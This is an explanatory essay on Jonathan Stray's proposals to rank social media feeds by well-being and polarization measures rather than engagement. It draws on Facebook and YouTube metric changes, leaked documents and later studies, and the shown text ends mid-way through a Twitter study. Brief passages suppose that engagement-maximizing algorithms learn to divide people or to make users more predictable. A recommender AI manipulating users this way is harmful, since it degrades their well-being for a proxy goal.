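# Jonathan Stray's case for aligning recommender systems with human values and well-being

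## How engagement ranking works, and what Facebook and YouTube had changed by 2019

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), argues that companies should judge and steer recommender systems by their effects on people and communities, not by engagement alone. These systems are the algorithms that select and order the posts, videos or products each user sees. According to CHAI (2021), Stray joined the center in June 2021 after a research fellowship at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose funders include Facebook and Google, and after teaching computer science and journalism at Columbia University.

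Engagement here means recorded user behavior, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Most large platforms rank content mainly by how much engagement they predict it will get.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan set out the steps for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and they differ little from one platform to the next. A fast, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a machine-learning model then predicts how likely this particular user is to click, like, comment and so on. It works mostly from past behavior: how did similar users react to similar posts? The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by their totals:

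score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

This formula is the core of the system's objective function, the quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible. The model makes the predictions, but people at the company choose the weights. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted. Twitter, now called X, released code in May 2026 that keeps the same structure (X, 2026). The code predicts fifteen kinds of action and gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, which lowers the ranking of posts likely to provoke them. A later step lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise fill the feed.

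The ranking depends heavily on the weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model predicts whether a user would click on each of two posts, comment on it, and answer "yes" if a survey asked whether it was worth their time.

| | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 1, 5, 0 | Score with weights 1, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
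| Post B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

With no weight on the survey answer, post A scores well above post B, and 0.50 of its 0.70 comes from the comment term. Post B moves ahead once the survey weight passes 0.9, so a weight of 1 reverses the order even though the predictions are the same. This user doesn't have to fill in a survey, because a model trained on the answers of people who did can estimate what everyone else would say.

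### What engagement stands in for

Engagement is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. A platform may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps some civic benefit, but these goals are too hard to measure for each post it could show someone. Platforms rank by engagement because they can record whether a user reacts to each post. The amount of data also matters. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views, although they also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, because there were orders of magnitude more views to learn from.

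Behavior can differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want or value when asked. Participants in Mozilla research described watching "guilty pleasures" they did not want recommended again, and clicking on some videos by accident. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) cites economists who found that people with imperfect self-control watch more television than they themselves think is good for them. A ranking system that learns only from viewing would count all of this as success.

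Split-second reactions are weak evidence of what users really want. This weakens the engineers' reply, as Narayanan reconstructs it, that they have no business overruling what people choose and that the data would show it if users wanted something else. Survey answers are an imperfect guide too. YouTube, in its own account of its recommendation system, observes that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Giving weight to survey answers corrects for split-second reactions but not for users' satisfaction with false claims.

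The usual tests also miss some effects that appear late or are spread across many people. Platforms test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, typically for a short period. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Harm to a whole society is even harder to detect this way, because the method assumes that one user's experience does not affect another's, and a change in public life affects both groups.

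One such outcome is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. It became central to Stray's later work. Researchers commonly measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 55. Engagement records contain no similar measure, because an insult and a friendly reply each count as one comment.

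### Facebook: from relevant content to "meaningful social interactions"

By the time Stray wrote, Facebook and YouTube, two of the largest platforms, had already tried to optimize for something other than raw engagement. He reconstructed what they did from company posts, published interviews, investor calls and papers by employees.

Facebook started from the claim that social media's effect on well-being depends on how people use it. In *Hard Questions*, its researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) argued that exchanging messages and comments with friends tends to help, while passive scrolling tends to hurt. They cited a University of Michigan experiment in which students assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students assigned to post or talk to friends. In a study that Facebook ran with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received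 more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The benefit came from one-to-one contact; broadcasting status updates was not enough. The post also mentions that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. Engagement scores typically count likes, so by Facebook's own evidence the ranking formula was rewarding some behavior associated with worse mental health.

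In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed at the time, presented the shift in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* as a move toward connecting with people and away from consuming media alone. According to Stray's reconstruction, managers gave the News Feed team a new measure of success, and engineers built a model to predict whether a post would lead to a meaningful interaction, then added its output to the ranking formula.

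What made an interaction meaningful? Zuckerberg's answer to an analyst, in Fox Business' *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2018), is the fullest public explanation that Stray found. For years Facebook had asked a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful. Now it would ask about interactions, including conversations away from Facebook that something in the feed had prompted. (Documents that leaked later showed a working score built from weighted likes, comments and reshares.)

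On the same call, Zuckerberg estimated that recent changes had cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 5%, or 50 million hours a day. This estimate is for the last quarter of 2017, before the News Feed overhaul to which it is often attributed. It covers an update to video recommendations and unspecified "other quality changes"; in its press release, the company mentioned showing fewer viral videos (Facebook, 2018). Stray takes the drop as a sign that the new objective had enough weight to change what people saw. That seems fair for video, but the figure isn't evidence either way for News Feed.

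The lost hours may also have earned Facebook relatively little. Its finance chief, David Wehner, told analysts that passive video earned less per unit of time than other uses, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said that the effect on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative". Quarterly revenue rose 47% on the year before. But the quality changes contributed to a fall of 700,000 in daily users in the United States and Canada, which a company in Facebook's position would take seriously. Facebook therefore showed that it would give up some engagement, but how much profit it would give up is unclear.

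Later research has given little support to the distinction between active and passive use that justified these changes. A meta-analysis of 141 studies covering about 145,000 people, *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health, wellbeing*, found that most of the associations were negligible, with correlations below 0.10 in size. Valkenburg and co-authors reviewed the same question and report that most studies did not support the expected links. They suggest that time spent on "active" or "passive" use is too coarse a category. Facebook asked its panel about something more specific than active use, so these results do not refute its metric. But they do mean that a rise in meaningful interactions would not have been good evidence of a rise in well-being, had the company announced one.

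### YouTube: from views to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube spoke publicly of satisfaction and responsibility but never of well-being. For the purposes of his paper, Stray explicitly assumes that satisfaction and well-being are nearly equivalent.

YouTube had already replaced one proxy by then. Around 2011 its system rewarded clicks, which were a poor measure of whether a video delivered what its title promised. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights could open video after video of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, urged the leadership to maximize watch time instead. When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. Goodrow reasoned that people who watch for longer are happier "by definition", as he told John Doerr for the book *Measure What Matters*. The company set a target of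 a billion hours of viewing a day, and engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2%, finding around 150 in 2016 alone.

YouTube began surveying viewers because watch time did not reliably show whether they were satisfied. Google later acknowledged that someone can watch for longer without having a positive experience. Stray, following Doerr, dates the first satisfaction measures to 2015; a YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation algorithm changed in 2016. YouTube has since described a method in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Since few people answer, a model predicts everyone else's ratings. Engineers test its predictions against real answers that they kept out of its training. Arab News reported on an early version, which used a "massive and ongoing"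 survey to promote videos that people would place among the best they had watched recently.

YouTube
 continued to optimize for engagement alongside satisfaction. A 2019 technical paper by YouTube staff, which Stray quotes, describes a system with both kinds of objective, in which likes and ratings both count as satisfaction. The system separated what people do from what they say less clearly than the company's public explanations did.

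The best-known result from this period came from another change, YouTube's decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos. Goodrow gave the example of "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, the policy had reduced watch time by 0.5%. After three months, watch time in the affected group had recovered and then risen, which Goodrow attributed to people looking for more satisfying things to watch. YouTube later reported only a gain, of 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on such videos. This is consistent with Goodrow's account if the drop came first.

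Both come from the company, without the underlying data, and Goodrow's explanation of the recovery is a guess. Still, a team that judged the policy on three weeks of watch time would have dropped it. The episode doesn't show how much watch time a platform would lose by ranking on survey answers, since YouTube was removing one kind of video by policy and not reweighting everything else.

By April 2019, according to Fortune, YouTube was also introducing a "quality watch time" metric, alongside another that tracked total time on the site.

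### What neither company published

Stray found no record that Facebook or YouTube had consulted users about which metric to adopt. In a shorter version of the argument, Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, he says more bluntly that Facebook's users supplied the survey answers that trained the model but had no say in what the company chose to measure. He admits that it is not obvious how to ask a billion people which metric to use.

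Facebook also never disclosed whether meaningful interactions increased after the News Feed change, and YouTube did not say how much satisfaction had risen. Neither company reported how its changes affected users' life satisfaction or sense of connection to others, or whether particular groups of users had ended up worse off. The companies may well have known some of this, but they mostly released data on hours of use, which the changes were supposed to make less important.

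Even complete survey results would have described only individual users. A feed could leave each user more satisfied while making supporters of opposing parties like one another less, and a question about a video's star rating would not measure that. Stray credited both companies with accepting at least a temporary loss of engagement. His employer took donations from both, though he received no money from either for the paper. He then used the two cases to develop his own process, whose first step is for a company to say which community it means to benefit.

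## 2020 to 2021: Stray proposes well-being and polarization measures as goals

In his 2020 paper, Stray proposed that companies choose a measure of community well-being and use it both as a target for a product's managers and as part of the algorithm's objective function. Community well-being is how well a group of people, such as a town or the members of a chat room, is doing, including conditions that can't be found by adding up individual satisfaction. One model is the OECD's Better Life Index, which combines statistics such as voter turnout and air pollution with survey questions about life satisfaction and feeling safe walking alone at night.

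Managers need the target because they can make changes that reweighting would not produce. A team judged on a community's well-being might stop personalizing the feed and show posts in chronological order.

### From choosing a community to checking the results

The process begins with the company deciding whose well-being to consider, and Stray wants it to make that choice explicit before it changes anything. On a platform with billions of users, considering all of them as one group would hide what happens in one city or to one age group. The choice can also include people who never use the product. When a navigation app sends traffic down a quiet street, the residents have to live with it whether or not they have the app.

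The community then helps choose the metric. Stray's example is WeBuildAI, a project in which researchers worked with a nonprofit that matches donated food with volunteer drivers and local charities. Participants from each group helped build numerical models of how they preferred to weigh factors such as travel time and neighborhood poverty against each other. For each donation, the models rank the possible matches and a voting rule selects one.

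A later project took the same approach to well-being itself. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes a questionnaire designed with university students and staff during the pandemic. A controlled experiment with 1,719 people found that it was more predictive and gave a better user experience than other well-being assessments, but did not test whether the university's actions in response made anyone better off. Both projects involved fairly small communities that organizers could reach. Stray left trying this on a large commercial platform to future research.

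Next, the company uses the metric to measure the product team's performance. It can add the metric to the objective function or use it to judge other design changes. Afterwards, the company checks how using the metric affected people, and changes the metric if it is causing harm. Transparency at every step lets the community take part and hold the company to account.

Checking the results may be the hardest part. The engineering standard IEEE 7010 suggests measuring the well-being of users and non-users before and after a platform introduces a new algorithm, then comparing how each group changed. Stray knew of no published example of such a comparison. Like the platforms' own tests, it would miss effects that reach both groups.

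Stray works through the case of a national news service that wants readers to meet opposing views and become more tolerant. Software can estimate each article's political position, which allows a simple formula:

diversity = average distance between the positions of every pair of articles

On an invented scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), articles at −1, 0 and 1 score 1.33, while articles at −0.2, 0 and 0.2 score 0.27. An algorithm could easily maximize this score. But the score describes the articles, not their readers, and Bail and colleagues found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization. The service could therefore raise its score while making readers more hostile.

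Stray concludes that the service should measure polarization or tolerance directly. The established well-being indexes include neither, so someone would have to develop and validate a new measure. The service would also have to decide which community to measure, since news readers belong to many overlapping communities based on place and interest.

### Why user controls are not enough

A company could avoid choosing a metric by giving people controls over their own feeds. Stray calls user control essential but insufficient. Controls must be few enough for people to manage, and most users will probably leave them alone, so the company's default settings still determine what most people see. Even if everyone got the feed they wanted, their choices could add up to a bad result for the group.

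The point about defaults shows only that somebody has to choose them, and a company could choose a chronological feed. The collective argument is stronger because it holds even if the controls work perfectly. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023) later gave evidence for it in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*. Someone who quits a platform still lives among publishers, politicians and relatives who respond to its incentives. In South Sudan, peacebuilders found that hate speech from Facebook reached fighters without internet access because other people passed it on.

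### The hazards Stray concedes

The proposal has to deal with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once it becomes a target. Publishers learn what raises a score and supply more of it, some of them for money or political influence. Stray's main remedy is to keep monitoring the metric and replace it when necessary. But a company that can replace its target can also drop one it is failing to meet, and the demand for transparency is the only safeguard against that.

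Another difficulty is that algorithms need frequent feedback, while well-being may change slowly, so companies have to pick short-term measures that they believe lead to long-term benefits. According to slides from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Orienting AI Toward Peace Beyond Moderation* (2023), users take three to six months to react to a ranking change, so early measurements can mislead, as they did with YouTube's tabloid videos.

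People also disagree about what a good outcome is. Stray proposes public deliberation, which gives a decision more legitimacy but does not guarantee agreement.

The effect on profits is uncertain too. If a shopping site uses past sales to test ranking low-carbon products higher, the test will show a loss because it leaves out any change in people's behavior. But customers might pay more for such products, and manufacturers might make more of them. Stray points to organic food, which is 22–35% more profitable than conventional food worldwide even though it usually costs more to produce. The comparison suits shopping better than social media, because users can't see the weights in a ranking formula the way shoppers can see an organic label. Stray accepts that social and business goals may not always coincide, and that companies may sometimes have to give up a feature or a whole business model.

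### What the leaked documents show about Facebook's metric

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric became a test of these ideas when internal documents leaked in 2021. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had emailed Facebook in 2018 to say that his company's most divisive content was spreading furthest. He blamed a ranking change that favored comments and reshares. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri take this account from the journalists Hagey and Horwitz, who reported in 2021 that Facebook's analysts had confirmed the problem, finding misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

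Goodhart's law explains much of this. The working score counted likes, comments and reshares instead of the survey panel's answers. Angry comments therefore raised the score too, which gave publishers who noticed a reason to provoke them.

Facebook's later experiments suggest that the weights mattered. When the company removed predicted comments and shares from the ranking of political content, visits fell by 0.18% and "anger" reactions by more than half. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined. Moving away from engagement-based ranking for health content cut misinformation by 12% and negative interactions by 7%. These results come from a small sample of the experiments Facebook ran. They measure what people saw and clicked, not how they felt about their opponents, a limit the 2023 paper acknowledges.

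The documents show that this score failed, but the score largely measured engagement, so its failure doesn't show that well-being proxies fail in general. The documents also don't show whether the panel's answers got better or worse, so it's unclear from them whether a measure closer to those answers would have worked.

Consulting publishers and political parties from the start might have helped, since they had a stake in the change and Facebook might have heard Peretti's complaint before the launch. A lack of evaluation explains the harm less well, because Facebook did evaluate the effects and its analysts reportedly found the harm. But nobody outside the company could see the findings or require a response. Stray's process calls for transparency, though a company can decline to follow it. The episode therefore weakens the case for relying on companies to run such a process voluntarily more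 than it weakens the case for a well-being metric.

Stray's own remedy is fuller disclosure. In *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021), an interview for Tech Policy Press, he suggested that companies publish something like court proceedings for each ranking change, explaining what they were trying to do, what data they had and why they decided as they did. Hendrix had raised a report that Mark Zuckerberg refused to turn down the amount of divisive content beyond the point where engagement suffered. Stray replied that outsiders could not judge such a choice without knowing what the setting did and what trade-offs it involved.

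### Why Stray turned to polarization

*Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) addresses polarization, an outcome that the news example had left without a measure. Stray argues that algorithm-driven platforms may be a useful place to intervene, even though they do not seem to be a primary driver of polarization at the country level.

He described the evidence to Hendrix. News chosen by algorithms seems no less politically diverse than news chosen by people. In the United States, polarization has risen fastest among older people, who use the internet less. Many rich countries with heavy social media use have seen no increase in polarization.

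Two experiments on whether Facebook use affects polarization had opposite results. Americans who left Facebook for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections became slightly less polarized, mainly in their positions on issues. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance became more polarized, apparently because their offline circles were less diverse than their online ones.

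Stray and his co-authors pointed out in 2023 that such experiments cannot capture the pressure platforms put on publishers and politicians. The comparison between countries should capture some of it, but countries differ in many other ways. This evidence fits Stray's modest conclusion that platforms have some influence, which varies with the setting.

His goal is conflict transformation, an idea from peacebuilding that means making conflict more constructive instead of suppressing or ending it. Democracy is an example, since people vote "instead of hitting each other with sticks". Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri relate this to the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's distinction between adversaries, who accept each other's right to fight for their position, and enemies, who try to destroy each other. People can therefore disagree sharply about policy without the conflict being destructive. A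 rise in affective polarization is the warning sign that conflict is becoming destructive.

### Moderation, ranking and presentation

A platform can change what content it allows (moderation), who sees which items (ranking), and the buttons and notices around them (presentation). Moderation addresses only a small part of the problem, because reports of crime or warnings about threats to children can inflame a conflict without breaking any rule. Moderators also make more errors in some languages than in others.

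Small changes in presentation can affect how people behave. When researchers replaced a "like" button with a "respect" button, more people clicked it on arguments they disagreed with. On a Reddit science forum, a short notice about acceptable comments nearly halved the number of comments that moderators had to delete.

The popular proposal for ranking is to show people more content from the other political side. One experiment asked people to subscribe to news sources with opposing politics. After a month, affective polarization had fallen by one point, which Stray compared with a rise of about half a point a year over recent decades. The effect is small, and it comes from professional news, which is only part of a social feed. Face-to-face contact between groups has a better record. A review of about 500 studies found that it reduces prejudice, but it works best when people meet as equals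 with common goals. Arguments between strangers online seldom satisfy those conditions, and Stray recalled a speaker at a peacebuilding conference who said that "unmediated chat polarizes".

Platforms could select for civility as well as diversity, using classifiers like those that already detect abuse. Stray thought this might be more effective than selecting for diversity alone, but he told Hendrix that he doubted it would work. Nobody was known to have tried it at scale, and a rule that suits the United States might not work in Azerbaijan. The classifiers also struggle with sarcasm and memes. A civility score could penalize people for being angry about mistreatment and would miss politely worded prejudice.

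### Putting the feeling thermometer into the feed

Stray did not expect any single fix to work everywhere, so he proposed that platforms continuously measure polarization. They could survey a sample of users with the feeling thermometer and track whether the gap between warmth toward their own political side and warmth toward the other side changes when a product changes. Managers would then see a harm that engagement figures leave out.

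A platform could go further and optimize for the answers. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, explain how. The platform links each response to the items that the person saw shortly before, and looks for content that tends to come before a smaller gap. A model trained on such data could predict the effect of other items, and the ranking formula would gain a term:

score = engagement score − weight × predicted increase in the warmth gap

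Stray called the prospect "kind of a scary thought", since the machine would learn how to move people's feelings. He gave two reasons for considering it anyway. The first is that education and public health also try to influence people, so influence is not wrong in itself. The second is that dividing people is an effective way to engage them, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement may learn to divide them unless its objective penalizes division.

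The second reason is a persuasive argument for monitoring, but optimization is harder to defend, partly because the measured effects are so small. Six months of altered feeds in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) changed thermometer scores by an average of 1.5 points, so the effect of a single post would be very hard to detect.

The gap can also shrink because people become disillusioned with their own party. If someone's rating of it falls from 80 to 60, the gap narrows by 20 points even though they like their opponents no better. Even a real fall in hostility may not be enough. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced animosity between parties but increased support for partisan violence. *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* warns in the abstract of its published version that optimizing for any metric may do harm.

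### Could a depolarizing feed silence justified dissent?

The best-developed objection to such systems arose over a related proposal. The researcher Aviv Ovadya argued for what he called bridging-based ranking in a February 2022 Belfer Center post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), and expanded the idea that May in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022). This kind of ranking favors content likely to build understanding or trust between groups that usually disagree. One possible signal is approval from both sides, so that a post liked by both liberals and conservatives ranks above an equally popular post liked by only one of those groups.

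Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, replied that a system pushed too hard to reduce polarization could treat disagreement itself as the problem. Clyde questioned whether climate campaigners should soften alarming news to reach more people, and argued that extreme positions sometimes move a society forward. Clyde also contrasted ranking with citizens' assemblies, whose members hear experts, argue with one another and leave with considered opinions. Users of a bridging feed see the content selected for them but don't go through that deliberation.

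Clyde was criticizing Ovadya, but the objection also applies to Stray, since both would rank content by its effect on division. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) summarizes a related complaint from a critic who, following the scholars Dan Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, regards arguments about polarization as ways to "avoid talking about racism, sexism, and inequality".

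Conflict transformation answers part of this. When Hendrix raised a similar challenge, Stray accepted that racial injustice was central to American politics and said the goal should be a "just peace", which deals with the injustices behind a conflict as well as the hostility. On this view, climate campaigners can keep their demands and their alarm, provided they don't treat opponents as less than human. Stray had also warned in his 2020 paper, before Clyde wrote, that a fall in measured polarization may only mean that minority voices "have been effectively silenced".

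These replies defend the aim better than they defend the measurement. A feeling thermometer gives the same reading whether opponents have come to respect a protest movement or have just stopped hearing about it. To tell the difference, a platform would need other evidence, such as whether posts by minority groups still reach people outside those groups and whether their members feel able to speak. Stray's demand that companies test what a metric actually measures supports such checks but does not specify them. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that destructive conflict may sometimes drive social change, and that left and right can "bridge" over a shared prejudice against a disadvantaged group.

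X's Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to posts, offers some evidence about the trade-off. The program replaced majority rule with an algorithm that rewards agreement between contributors who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that participation then became less partisan and notes more helpful, but fewer notes were resolved and negative interactions among contributors increased. The study can't rule out other causes, and its results may not apply to news feeds. Still, the loss of coverage resembles what Clyde feared, because an accurate note may never appear if only one side accepts it.

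Clyde's objection is a good reason not to make reducing polarization the only goal, or even the dominant one. Stray told Hendrix much the same thing. He said constructive debate had to be balanced against liberty, agency and other values, and he was already working on a list of what those values should be. But the objection does not make engagement ranking the safer choice, and Clyde did not defend it. Engagement ranking also affects whose views spread, and on Facebook it gave publishers a reason to be divisive.

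## 2022 to 2025: Which human values to build into ranking, and which signals could carry them

Before he drew up that list of values, Stray had studied how companies already changed their ranking to serve a particular value. In *What are you optimizing for?*, which began as a 2020 workshop paper, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) found that many cases followed the same process, which they called "values engineering". A company has people label examples according to some value, then trains a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to find similar items.

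Clickbait was an early case. Systems that ranked by predicted clicks rewarded misleading headlines, so engineers tried simple corrections, such as measuring how long a reader stayed on a page before coming back. These worked less well than classifiers trained on headlines that people had marked as clickbait. Engineers can use such a classifier to remove the items it flags, lower their scores, or favor product changes that make clickbait rarer.

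This method can handle only one problem at a time, often after the problem has spread, and each new classifier may take months or years to build. Designers also tend to notice the problems that bother them and their friends. A fix can cause new problems too. For example, a company that switches from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for time spent may get less clickbait but more addiction.

Stray and his co-authors proposed four other directions:

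- **Useful measures of alignment.** Researchers would agree on standard tests for each kind of recommender, drawing on the well-being measures that governments use.
- **Participatory design.** The people affected would help design and run the system, as drivers and charities did in the food donation project.
- **Interactive value learning.** The system would learn what users want through a continuing exchange with them, instead of inferring it from how they scroll.
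- **Informed, deliberative judgment.** Users might see a summary of a month's recommendations, think it over, and rate how well it matched their goals.

The monthly review would avoid split-second reactions. But it would produce only one answer for a whole month of posts, and engineers would have to work out which posts mattered.

### From a list of values to a ranking change

The employer of two of the five authors had kept their names off earlier versions of that paper. Companies took part more openly in the next paper, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues released as a preprint in 2022 and published as a 57-page journal article in 2024. Four of its 22 authors worked at Meta, two at Spotify and one at Google. Most of the others came from universities, nonprofits and the BBC.

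Stray and his coauthors based their list of values on four existing compilations, including a survey of AI ethics policies and a large BBC study of users. The Partnership on AI then invited its member organizations to a workshop, which about 40 people attended. Of the 29 who gave their background beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all were based in the United States, so the authors added ideas from other traditions, such as African philosophies that emphasize bonds among people. The final list has 32 values, including privacy, accuracy, tolerance and awe. Stray and his coauthors did not rank them or claim that the list was complete.

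To show how a company might act on a value, they describe a team that wants to make a news recommender more politically diverse. The team first looks for ways this could backfire. It then asks human raters whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, trains a model on their answers and adds the model's predictions to the ranking. If a test shows that engagement falls, the team has to persuade colleagues that the added diversity is worth the loss. Afterwards it sets a "guardrail", a limit on how far later product changes may reduce diversity.

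All of this happens after someone at the company has decided that diversity matters. Stray's 2020 process started earlier, by selecting a community whose members would help choose the metric. The synthesis lists a fair way of making such decisions among its open problems, so its practical advice covers the part of the job that companies already knew how to do.

The technical part can be difficult too, as well-being shows. According to the article's appendix, users should see content that brings them contentment and joy in the short and long term, and platforms should help them feel satisfied with their lives. Psychologists can measure life satisfaction by asking people in a questionnaire how much they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent." The appendix suggests two designs, screen-time limits and encouragement of active use. Neither is a ranking formula,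 and later research has found little support for the idea that active use is better for people.

A company could add well-being to the ranking formula by predicting users' answers to such a questionnaire and giving the prediction some weight, as YouTube does with its star ratings. But answers about someone's life are much harder to use than answers about a video, because they also depend on work, health and family, and may take months to change. Stray and colleagues call long-term well-being a major open problem.

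There is also some doubt about how much ranking affects well-being. Metzler and Garcia (2023), in *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, judged the evidence that algorithms drive unhealthy behavior "very thin". When Facebook spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006, for example, it had a moderate effect on depression, although the site did not yet use recommender algorithms. Metzler and Garcia warn that short studies of individuals would miss slow effects. Still, if ranking contributes little to the problem, changing it may not help much.

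Several other open problems involve conflicting interests. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos, and the platform has to choose between giving the user control and protecting their health. Musicians compete for listeners' attention, so promoting one means promoting another less. Mathematical methods can balance such interests, but only after someone has decided how much weight to give each.

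Most people ignore user controls, so the authors suggest controls that people would use for another reason, such as the "respect" button, which sends a message to the poster and also gives the algorithm information. Most systems predict only the user's immediate response. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of a whole sequence of choices, could let a system plan over weeks. But the system could also learn to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to engage.

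### What companies have learned about other signals

Much of what companies know about alternatives to engagement is unpublished. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Stray co-wrote, collects some of it from a one-day workshop. The 18 participants included people from seven major platforms, and the paper mostly reports what they said without naming their companies. It also cites public evidence where possible, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

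They discuss several kinds of non-engagement signal, meaning ranking information that does not come from engagement:

| Signal | Example | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" | A random sample, so the most active users don't dominate | Few answers, which depend on the wording |
| User control | "See less like this" | Often matches survey answers and quality ratings | Usually a few percent of users at most |
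| Quality rating | Paid raters judge how informative a post is | Does not depend on what viewers click | Costly, and raters disagree |
| Content classifier | A model detects clickbait or abuse | Can score every post | Repeats errors and biases in its training labels |

Any alternative has to compete with a ranking method that is good at keeping people on a platform. In a 2020 experiment, users given a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months.

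But in the long run, adding quality signals to engagement ranking can keep people using a platform even longer. Facebook removed some of these signals for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years it was less active. YouTube's limits on tabloid-style videos had shown a similar reversal within three months. Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, which would count against both policies. The Facebook result also supports the argument, made in Lawfare by writers with long experience of large platforms, that a company that wants to last can't focus on engagement alone.

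The evidence for surveys is weaker. Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. This may not be typical, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, describes their use in recommendation as "far from pervasive". Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

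Survey answers are hard to predict, partly because the data is sparse. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak are a poor guide to whether one person wants to see one post, but they can still be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12%.

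Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. Nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered options up to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. More worryingly, a company can test questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a change it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing a question for that reason weakens the claim that surveys let users decide what the algorithm should value, though it may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation.

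Controls can help even though few people use them. Facebook users gave negative feedback about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. Yet when engineers trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. But the users who click such buttons are not a random sample, and some report posts to suppress an opponent's views.

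None of these signals has had much measurable effect on well-being. Ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) over one to six months. The leaked documents describe a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people, which found no difference in general well-being between those with the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the platform rose by 0.5%.

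The best-known attempt to raise well-being through ranking produced no detectable improvement, which is a problem for Stray's 2020 proposal. The result isn't conclusive, because an average can hide a larger effect on a small group, and these experiments don't capture how publishers respond to a new formula. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". It is possible to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but quite difficult to make people's lives better in general.

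### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking by stated preferences would at least make feeds less hostile. They studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

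The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). After reading the political tweets it selected, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own.

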